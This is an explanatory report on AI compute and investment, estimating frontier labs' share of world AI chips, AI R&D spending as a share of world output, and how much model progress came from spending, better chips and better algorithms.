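The labs that started the AI boom use a minority of the chips bought during it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) together used about 20 to 30 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how many of the chips sold by then were already running. The total was probably still below half with Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab included.

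These figures cover everything the labs do, including serving customers. If research took about half of the three labs' compute, as it did at OpenAI, it used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's supply.

Much of the remaining compute belongs to the same parent companies. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but roughly half of its share went to its cloud business, and some of the rest ran systems such as recommendations. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that Meta used about half of its compute to choose which posts and advertisements to show. Smaller AI companies, openly available models, and AI for biology, robotics and video also use chips.

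Research can grow faster than AI investment for some time, because the labs can take over chips now used for other work. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the top two labs start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year, while the world's supply triples. Their share reaches 40 per cent in two and a half years and about 80 per cent within five.

That reserve is large but finite. Epoch AI's central estimates for the five biggest labs add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s in December 2025, or 38 per cent of the roughly 16 million in operation worldwide. If the world had then stopped adding AI chips, the five labs could have increased their computing power about 2.6-fold by taking over all the others. At the fourfold annual growth OpenAI achieved in 2024 and 2025, they would have reached that limit in about eight months.

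### Research as a share of the world economy

The budgets above allow a rough estimate of AI R&D spending in 2026.

Anthropic spent about $19 billion on compute in the first nine months. If it spends about $12 billion more in the last quarter and about 65 per cent of the total goes to R&D, its R&D compute would come to about $20 billion. OpenAI's would be $25 billion if it again splits its compute evenly between R&D and other uses.

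Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceX's AI division don't publish comparable budgets. At the end of 2025, they together had slightly more compute than OpenAI and Anthropic, which paid about $23 billion for compute that year. At the same price, the three would have used about $25 billion worth. If that doubled in 2026, roughly in line with hyperscaler capex, and half went to R&D, their R&D compute would come to another $25 billion.

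The central estimate includes $20 billion for all other developers, which is close to a guess. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent only a few hundred million dollars a year, but Alibaba, Amazon, Microsoft and many others also develop models. Staff costs add 25 per cent to the compute total. This is lower than the ratios of staff costs to compute spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, because not all staff do research and because compute has been growing faster than headcount.

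| 2026, $ billion | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, R&D compute | 15 | 20 | 22 |
| OpenAI, R&D compute | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, R&D compute | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| All others, R&D compute | 5 | 20 | 45 |
| Staff (15%, 25% or 35% of compute) | 8 | 23 | 48 |
| Total | 63 | 113 | 185 |
| Share of GWP | 0.05% | 0.09% | 0.15% |

A second method estimates R&D spending from the share of chips used for it. If the five biggest labs use 38 per cent of the world's AI compute and half of that is for R&D, their R&D uses 19 per cent of the total. The same share of this year's $1 trillion of AI investment is $190 billion, or 0.15 per cent of GWP, excluding staff costs. This is higher than the central estimate largely because of timing. Builders are paying now for data centres that labs will rent in later years, while the labs' current bills are mostly for chips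 from earlier years, when investment was much smaller. The method also assumes that R&D will get the same share of the new chips as of the old ones.

Together, the two methods suggest that AI R&D takes about 0.1 per cent of GWP, and probably between 0.05 and 0.2 per cent. The biggest uncertainty is how much Google, Meta and the many smaller developers spend, because the two labs with the best data account for only about half of the central estimate.

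The world spends roughly 2 per cent of its output on R&D of all kinds. AI therefore accounts for about a twentieth of R&D spending, or a tenth at the top of the range. But if AI R&D spending tripled every year, as OpenAI's compute spending has, it would match the world's current total R&D spending in under three years.

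## How does extra spending become more capable AI?

Extra spending pays for more computation, and a model trained with more computation generally predicts text better and can do more. But each improvement of the same size takes several times as much computation as the one before, so companies have had to keep multiplying their budgets to maintain a steady pace.

### From dollars to chips

Much of the money goes to Nvidia, whose chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. Its revenue from data-centre computing hardware rose ninefold, from $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025, on Epoch AI's figures.

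AI chips made up an average of 44 per cent of the cost of final training runs for models released between late 2015 and 2023, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). The rest of the servers made up 29 per cent, the network linking the servers 17 per cent and energy 9 per cent. These figures leave out the data-centre building.

A company also has to buy much more hardware than one training run uses up. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the training run cost only $40 million. The $40 million covers electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. They assumed that hardware loses about 28 per cent of its value each year as better chips come out. After the run, the same machines could run experiments, train later models or serve customers.

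### Training compute since the 1950s

For most of the history of AI, training compute grew about as fast as chips improved. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of more than 100 milestone systems dating back to 1952. Until 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months. That roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Nearly all of this growth could therefore have come from better chips, without researchers spending more on each system.

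Around 2010, as researchers took up deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), the doubling time for training compute fell to about six months. This fourfold yearly growth was far faster than chips were improving. In late 2015, large companies also began training a few models with 10 to 100 times the usual compute, starting with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. Compute for these models doubled about every ten months, but Sevilla and colleagues had data on so few of them that the slower growth might have been noise.

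Earlier estimates of how fast training compute was growing had disagreed widely. Sevilla and colleagues recount that a 2018 analysis of 15 systems found compute doubling every 3.4 months, while a 2021 analysis found that growth had nearly stalled, because GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. They attribute the disagreement to small samples that mixed unusually large models with ordinary ones.

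In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with three times as many estimates and found growth of 4.1 times a year between 2010 and May 2024. Among models that ranked in the top ten for compute when they came out, growth slowed around 2018 to 4.2 times a year. Epoch's tentative explanation is that early deep-learning researchers were using only a little of the computing power already available, so they could expand very quickly until they needed large clusters of their own.

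Individual models have followed the trend fairly closely. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in May 2020, with about 3 × 10^23 operations. Fourfold annual growth from there gives 1 × 10^25 by the release of GPT-4 and 4 × 10^25 by the release of Google's Gemini Ultra. Epoch estimates that the two models used 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* now estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 1,700 times as many as GPT-3. Labs now publish few such figures, so there may have been larger runs.

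### More money, longer runs and better chips

A lab can increase training compute by using more chips, using faster chips or running them for longer. Epoch AI estimated that, since 2018, the number of chips in a frontier run has grown by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of the run by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. Measured in doublings, more chips account for about 40 per cent of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest.

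This doesn't show how much of the growth came from money, because faster chips also cost more. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, adjusted for inflation, and is roughly 200 times as powerful. A dollar spent on the newer chip therefore buys about 37 times as much computing power.

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier training runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9. Pricing every run at cloud rental rates made the costs about twice as high but gave almost the same growth, a factor of 2.5 a year. If compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, rising budgets accounted for about three-fifths of the doublings in compute. Epoch's latest figures have compute growing by a factor of 5 a year and costs by a factor of 3.5, which raises the budget share to nearly four-fifths. The two estimates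 cover different models and years, so the share may not really have risen, but in both of them higher spending contributed more than better chips did.

Longer training runs account for part of this rising cost, since a lab that uses its chips on one model for an extra month can't use them for anything else. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Dividing the 3.5-fold annual growth in cost by 1.4 leaves 2.5-fold growth in the value of the hardware used at any one time, which matches Cottier and colleagues' estimate of growth in the purchase price of training hardware.

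| Source of growth in training compute | Growth per year | Part of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| More valuable hardware in each run | 2.5× | 57% |
| Longer runs | 1.4× | 21% |
| More compute per dollar | 1.43× | 22% |
| Training compute | 5× | 100% |

The figure for growth in compute per dollar comes from dividing growth in compute by growth in cost, but direct measurements come close to it. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Their speed at the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI doubled every 1.43 years and their prices doubled roughly every five years, so computing power per dollar grew by a factor of 1.4 each year. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data, took more than three years to double. Chips that calculate faster than they can fetch data spend more time waiting, so the gain in practice may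 be smaller.

If a lab's budget and the length of its training runs stayed fixed, it would have to wait almost six and a half years for better chips to give it ten times as much training compute. On the actual trend, frontier labs have achieved the same increase in about 17 months.

Training runs can't keep getting longer. A lab that starts a very long run commits itself to the methods it had at the start, and a competitor that begins later with better methods and chips can overtake it. Epoch put the longest worthwhile run at about nine months and expected frontier labs to reach it around 2027, though possibly as late as 2029. To keep up fivefold growth after that, labs would have to multiply the value of the hardware in each run by 3.5 each year instead of 2.5.

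In 2024, Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Grok 4's training run may have come close to that cost earlier. If its chips rented for $2 an hour each and averaged a quarter of their top speed of 10^15 operations a second, the run would have cost about $1.1 billion. A company that owned its chips might have paid half that.

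### What ten times more compute buys

Most training compute has traditionally gone into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Researchers measure how well the model predicts by its loss, a number that falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next.

Loss falls with compute in a regular way that researchers call a scaling law. In its simplest form:

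loss = k ÷ C^α

Here C is training compute, k is a constant, and the exponent α sets how quickly loss falls as compute grows. The formula assumes the lab divides its compute sensibly between a bigger model and more training text. Multiplying compute by ten divides the loss by 10^α, however much compute the lab was using before.

If the exponent is 0.05, roughly what early studies of language models found, ten times as much compute divides the loss by 10^0.05, or about 1.12, a cut of 11 per cent. The table starts from an imaginary $10 million training run with a loss of 1 and keeps chips and algorithms the same.

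| Cost of run | Compute | Loss | Fall from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 | 1.00 | – |
| $100 million | 10 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| $1 billion | 100 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| $10 billion | 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.09 |

The first cut in loss costs an extra $90 million, while the last, which is slightly smaller, costs an extra $9 billion. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute (2^20). A common explanation is that a model learns frequent patterns early, and the remaining patterns are rarer and take far more text to learn. Under the formula, more compute always lowers the loss, but a lab whose budget grew by the same number of dollars each year would see smaller and smaller gains.

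The real curve also has a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly. More compute can only reduce the loss above that floor. OpenAI doesn't know where the floor is for its own test data, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. The company expects progress on this measure to slow as models approach the floor, but thinks small gains there will correspond to larger jumps in intelligence.

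Small changes in loss can go with large changes in ability, so the 11 per cent cut from spending ten times the money can matter more than its size suggests. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the loss of several OpenAI models on the company's main test set. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could also reason through problems step by step. That 8 per cent cut would take about 5.4 times as much compute, assuming an exponent of 0.05 and no improvement in algorithms. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. The company couldn't tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, so a lab planning a larger run can forecast the model's loss much better than its abilities.

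The return on compute looks different on other measures of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, while labs were multiplying their compute. But the length of task that an AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need, grows by a multiple rather than a fixed amount. A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, found that models trained with ten times as much compute could handle tasks about five times as long. Better algorithms account for some of that gain. Qwen2 72B, a Chinese model, used about as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but could do much longer tasks.

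The scaling law's diminishing returns are in prediction, so we can't infer from them whether a model's economic value rises more slowly or more quickly than its cost.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Labs now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The model attempts many problems, such as writing a program that must pass certain tests, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. This takes a lot of compute because the model must generate all those attempts, many of which are long.

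A few years ago, pretraining took 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to Epoch AI, so the size of the pretraining run was a reasonable guide to a model's abilities. The table shows how far this has changed, using figures that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published in December 2026. It takes them from *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The capability scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

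| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had by far the best pretraining and scored ten points more than GPT-4o. OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 and 22 points more than it did. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet's score rose from 130 to 140 over three versions with almost no change in loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) still calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds.

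Reasoning models also use more compute each time they run, because they write out long chains of working before they answer and can try several approaches and check the results. Some of the data centres that companies build to serve customers therefore give those customers more capable AI, as well as allowing companies to serve more of them. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

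Progress sped up at about the time labs adopted these methods. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, and that growth in the task lengths measured by METR sped up by 40 per cent that October. thezvi concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the stages after pretraining.

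Pretraining has since started to improve quickly again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss across 13 OpenAI models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and compute. The test data are a small sample of OpenAI's own code, so the size of the acceleration is uncertain, but the figures make it hard to argue that pretraining had run out of room to improve.

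However, the best models don't necessarily need record-breaking training runs. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. That includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, though a commenter there points out that the most powerful Claude models may have used more.

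At the prices used above for Grok 4, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $220 million, about 2 per cent of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026. These models are evidence against the simplest version of the investment thesis, that labs make better models mainly by paying for bigger final runs. A broader version is still tenable, because Anthropic's total spending on research compute was growing fast, and the size of the final run doesn't show what that money achieved.

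### How fast the world's supply of compute is growing

All of these uses draw on the same supply of chips. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The 2023 surge followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. There may also have been a lull between chip generations, since the sales data ended before Nvidia recorded any revenue from its new Rubin chips.

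This estimate is for new chips. Epoch had earlier estimated that the world's total installed AI computing capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023.

Slower growth in spending explains much of the slowdown. The table adds up Epoch's quarterly estimates of spending on AI chips, in 2025 dollars, and multiplies the growth in spending by the improvement in computing power per dollar.

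| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Improvement in computing power per dollar | Growth in computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1× | 1.23× | 3.8× |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6× | 1.91× | 3.1× |

In 2024, spending accounted for about 85 per cent of the growth in computing power, measured in doublings. Its share fell to just over 40 per cent in 2025, because buyers switched to Nvidia's much better Blackwell chips. Computing power per dollar had hardly improved between early 2023 and mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year. Over the whole period it improved by 49 per cent a year, so 2025 was exceptional. If chips had improved at that average rate, the computing power sold in 2025 would have grown 2.4-fold instead of 3.1-fold. As with hyperscaler capex, nearly all the extra spending in both years came from a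 rise in its share of the world economy.

The computing power used in frontier training runs has been growing fivefold a year, while the supply of new chips has grown 2.5-fold. Two factors multiply to give this twofold difference. Runs have become longer, which accounts for a factor of 1.4, and each frontier run has used a larger share of the world's chips every year, which accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.4. Labs have also needed to bring more of those chips together, and the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Once the top labs are using most of the world's chips, they can keep up this pace only if chip production speeds up. Epoch AI thinks that would require dramatic economic changes, given how much companies already invest.

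## How much of the progress came from spending, and how much from better algorithms?

Bigger budgets for final training runs account for roughly 35 to 45 per cent of the growth in frontier models' effective compute since 2020. Better chips account for a little over a tenth, and better algorithms for the rest, probably about half. These shares are uncertain, mainly because nobody knows exactly how fast algorithms have improved. Figures that Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 suggest that bigger runs mattered much less for its own recent models.

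### Comparing models of equal ability

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much compute it took to train models of about equal ability from different years. Labs often keep the amount of compute secret. Ability is also hard to track over many years, because models soon score close to 100 per cent on any one test, and the test then no longer separates good models from better ones.

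An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter compares GPT-3, from 2020, with OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b model, which took about as much compute to train but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The essay uses results from other GPT models to estimate how much extra compute it used to take to improve that much. This suggests that algorithms became two to five times as efficient each year.

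Some studies pick one level of ability and plot the least compute any model had needed to reach it by each date. The slope of the line gives the yearly gain in efficiency. With so few models to plot, one pair can produce an absurd result. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a 244-million-fold gain in a year (5^12).

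Other studies fit an equation to all the models at once. In a simple version:

ability = constant + a × log₁₀(compute) + b × years

Here a is the improvement from ten times as much compute, and b is the improvement from a year of algorithmic progress at the same compute. A year of algorithmic progress gives the same improvement as multiplying compute by 10^(b/a). If a is 0.37 and b is 0.29, for example, that is about six times as much compute.

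Such an equation can go wrong if it assumes that every lab has equally good methods at a given time. If the labs with the best methods also have the most chips, some of the effect of the methods is wrongly attributed to the chips. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that assumptions like this could make estimates much too high or too low. By his estimate, progress could be up to nine times slower than one published figure.

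### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold

The usual estimate of past algorithmic progress is a threefold gain in efficiency each year, which halves the compute needed for a given ability about every eight months. It comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues that covered only the pretraining of models from 2012 to 2023, so it leaves out later gains from reinforcement learning. With updated data, its 95 per cent interval runs from 1.5 to 64. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also estimated a threefold gain in 2025, with an interval from 2 to 40.

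Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round the problem of tests that models outgrow by combining 38 of them. They put the tests and 179 models on a single scale, much as chess ratings can cover both players and puzzles. Their formula is:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the test's difficulty. The researchers fixed their scale by setting D to 0 and α to 1 for WinoGrande, a common-sense test. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 gives a predicted score of 83 per cent on that test, and GPT-5's 2.65 gives 93 per cent. The gap is only ten points because the test is easy for both models, so researchers need harder tests to measure the improvement well.

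The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI combined capability with training compute and found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year. This estimate depends heavily on the method. The main approach gave intervals ranging from 2-fold to 50-fold a year across model families. A standard regression gave 20-fold, and direct comparisons of models gave a central estimate of 10-fold, with results from 2-fold to 400-fold.

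Aaron Scher reported much faster progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he plotted how the least compute needed to reach it fell over time. The median gain was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgement, was almost 60-fold. He forecast a 20-fold gain for the following year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200.

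Critics pointed out that the results ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year across levels, which suggests that the method is very sensitive to which models reach each level. The twofold figure came from models released within about five weeks of one another. One critic also suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B had inflated the result, because xAI and Meta had used enormous compute to make up for weaker methods, and almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. When Scher reran the analysis without those two models, the median stayed at 16, but the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. This answers most of the objection, although a precise estimate shouldn't change that much when two models are removed.

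Missing models are harder to deal with. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but Scher couldn't include it because there is no good public estimate of how much it used. Including it would have made the gain at that level look smaller.

Even so, the same critic agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress. He predicted that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, would fall about 13-fold within a year.

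Scher measured how quickly other developers catch up, and matching an existing model is easier than building a better one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says that because Chinese labs are behind, they can train on the leaders' outputs, adopt methods that American labs have already shown to work, and buy the same training tasks and specialised data at lower prices. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind American labs, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. Labs at the frontier can't learn from a leader in this way, so their efficiency gains are probably slower than Scher's figures.

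The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess that AI methods become ten times as efficient each year, including gains from the stages after pretraining, but suggests that even this may be too high. DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so at that rate its methods would be about a million times as efficient, although the two designs aren't very different.

| Source | Models covered | Gain per year | Range |
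|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 paper | 2012–2023, pretraining only | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2–40× |
| Ho and colleagues | Up to late 2025, mostly pretraining | 6× | 2–50× |
| Epoch AI's essay | All training, by judgement | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | 2023–2025, catching up | 16–60× | 2–200× (forecast) |

Threefold and sixfold are the best figures to use for the frontier since 2020. Threefold fits the earlier years better and sixfold the later ones, though this evidence does not rule out tenfold.

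### Dividing up the growth

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, effective compute grew 15-fold. Compute's part of that growth, measured in logarithms, is:

log 5 ÷ (log 5 + log 3) = 59 per cent

Compute grew fivefold a year. With a sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, effective compute grew 30-fold a year, and compute accounted for 47 per cent of that growth. Algorithms contribute more than half whenever their yearly gain exceeds fivefold.

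Spending accounts for even less of the progress, because some of the extra compute came from better chips. The cost of a frontier training run has risen about 3.5-fold a year, so we can replace log 5 in the numerator with log 3.5.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Higher spending | Better chips | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| 6× | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| 10× | 32% | 9% | 59% |
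| 20× | 27% | 8% | 65% |

Growth of the world economy explains one or two points of the spending column, and the rising share of the economy invested in AI explains the rest. Even if algorithmic progress were only twofold, the bottom of most of the published ranges, spending on final runs would account for just 54 per cent of the growth.

The spending column also includes the cost of longer training runs, which don't require new data centres. If algorithms give a sixfold gain, longer runs account for 10 of spending's 37 points, and more valuable hardware accounts for the other 27.

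The choice of cost estimate matters about as much. Cottier and colleagues estimated that training costs grew 2.4-fold a year. With compute growing 4.2-fold a year, spending would then account for 35 per cent of the progress if algorithms improved threefold a year, and 27 per cent if they improved sixfold.

However, the column covers only final training runs. Labs also pay for researchers and experiments, and the table lists their discoveries under better algorithms. It doesn't show how much of that progress depended on rising budgets.

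### What the comparison misses

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) studied how much of the measured gain comes from better training data. They trained small models using different combinations of published training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. By 2025, newer data had cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer designs and training methods had cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

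That is well below the other estimates, perhaps because the training runs were so small. The largest used 10^19 operations, about 30,000 times fewer than GPT-3. Patel and Han also used only public methods and data, and they studied only pretraining. They suspect that carefully chosen data helps small models most, since these have less capacity to spare for poor data. They also think that new designs helped mainly by making huge runs possible. For example, a method that stops training from breaking down across thousands of chips may save no computation in a small run.

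Labs also pay for data. Surge AI, which sells training data, has had revenue of more than $1 billion, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on data is in the billions, according to Epoch AI's essay. Estimates of the cost of a training run leave out this spending, so the split above counts the resulting improvements as better algorithms, even though labs may have gotten them by buying data.

The contributions of algorithms and compute are also hard to separate when a method saves more in bigger runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by comparing the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design. The transformer was about six times as efficient in runs of 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient at about 10^17, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. They projected that it would be about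 91 times as efficient at the scale of the original 2017 transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to runs of 10^23 operations and found a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold, or 2.23-fold a year. Most of the gain came from the transformer and a 2022 change in how labs divided compute between a bigger model and more training text, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes as fixing a mistake. If that is right, a few good ideas became more valuable as labs paid for bigger runs, and the yearly gains didn't require a constant supply of new ones.

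This result is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues' largest experiments used about 10^18 operations, so they had to extrapolate across a further factor of 100,000. They also tested few recent methods. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists many that they left out, such as the latest versions of mixture of experts, in which the model uses only a few parts of its network, called experts, for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses one expert for every token and chooses eight more from 256 others.

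*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses an invented example to show how algorithms that help more in larger runs affect the split between spending and algorithms. Mixture of experts might reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations, but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A researcher who measures the gain in the larger run credits algorithms with the full factor of 4, although most of it appears only because somebody paid for a run 100,000 times as big. Davidson thinks AI companies probably measure their own progress every few months. Their runs don't grow much in that time, so the effect of scale distorts their figures much less than it distorts a comparison across a decade.

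Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, creates a different problem. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the abilities of Google's BERT model and took only 3 per cent as much compute to train, so comparing the two training runs suggests a gain of more than thirtyfold. But training DistilBERT required BERT first, and the two runs together took 103 per cent as much compute as BERT alone. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability without necessarily helping anyone to build a better model, which is another reason why Scher's catch-up figures are so high.

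Comparisons of training compute also leave out the compute a model uses when it runs. Early reasoning models matched the scores of previous models on GPQA (science) and MATH (mathematics) with about a tenth of the training compute. They did so partly by using more compute on each answer, so the saving in training compute overstates the algorithmic advance.

Extra inference compute could explain a large part of recent progress. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, but by only 6 among models without reasoning. We can't attribute the whole difference to inference compute, because reinforcement learning also made the models better reasoners. There is too little public data on the compute used after pretraining to separate the two effects, and none of the estimates above fully captures the improvements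 made after pretraining.

Finally, the measured gain depends on which tests the researchers choose. Labs can train their models for well-known benchmarks, which makes newer models look more efficient than they are at ordinary work. Labs also prioritize different skills. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, than their overall capability predicted, and that several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. A study based on programming tests would therefore rate Anthropic's algorithms more highly than one based on image tests.

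### What Anthropic's figures change

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. His judgement deserves more weight than any single outside estimate because he knows how much compute Anthropic used for training, while outsiders have to guess this figure for most frontier labs. If training compute had been growing fivefold a year, algorithms would have needed to improve more than fivefold a year to contribute over half of the progress, which fits the sixfold estimate.

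Kaplan's figures for training compute suggest that the share due to algorithms may have been much larger than that. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, many with far fewer, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Some of the models below 10^26 operations advanced the frontier.

OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2 × 10^25 operations. At fivefold growth a year, a frontier model three years later would have taken about 2.5 × 10^27. A Claude model trained with 10^26 operations used a twenty-fifth of that. It used five times as much compute as GPT-4, which is growth of 1.7-fold a year over the three years.

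The table repeats the earlier calculation for such a model, assuming that compute per dollar improved by the same 1.43-fold a year as before.

| | Frontier trend | Claude model at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute per year | 5× | 1.7× |
| Compute's part, if algorithms gain 3× a year | 59% | 33% |
| Compute's part, if algorithms gain 6× a year | 47% | 23% |
| Spending's part, if algorithms gain 3× a year | 46% | 11% |
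| Spending's part, if algorithms gain 6× a year | 37% | 8% |

For a model like this, bigger budgets for the final training run accounted for only about a tenth of the growth in effective compute since GPT-4. Better chips alone could have provided most of the extra compute.

This is one comparison between two companies, and it probably gives a low estimate of how much spending contributed. GPT-4 was the best model of its time, while Anthropic's figure covers most of a range that includes smaller models and may leave out its most powerful ones. Other labs may also depend more on compute than Anthropic does. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

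Anthropic has some interest in how efficient people think it is, but disclosing the figures also has disadvantages for the company. McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure helps competitors. He also used the figures to argue that regulators should cover models trained with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold, and said this might affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

*My picture of the present in AI* suggests that algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress. That guess is hard to believe if compute grows fivefold a year and supplies the rest, because algorithms would then have to improve 11-fold a year to account for 60 per cent of progress, and 625-fold to account for 80 per cent. With the slower compute growth of 1.7-fold a year, they would have to improve only about twofold and ninefold, which is well within the range of the published estimates.

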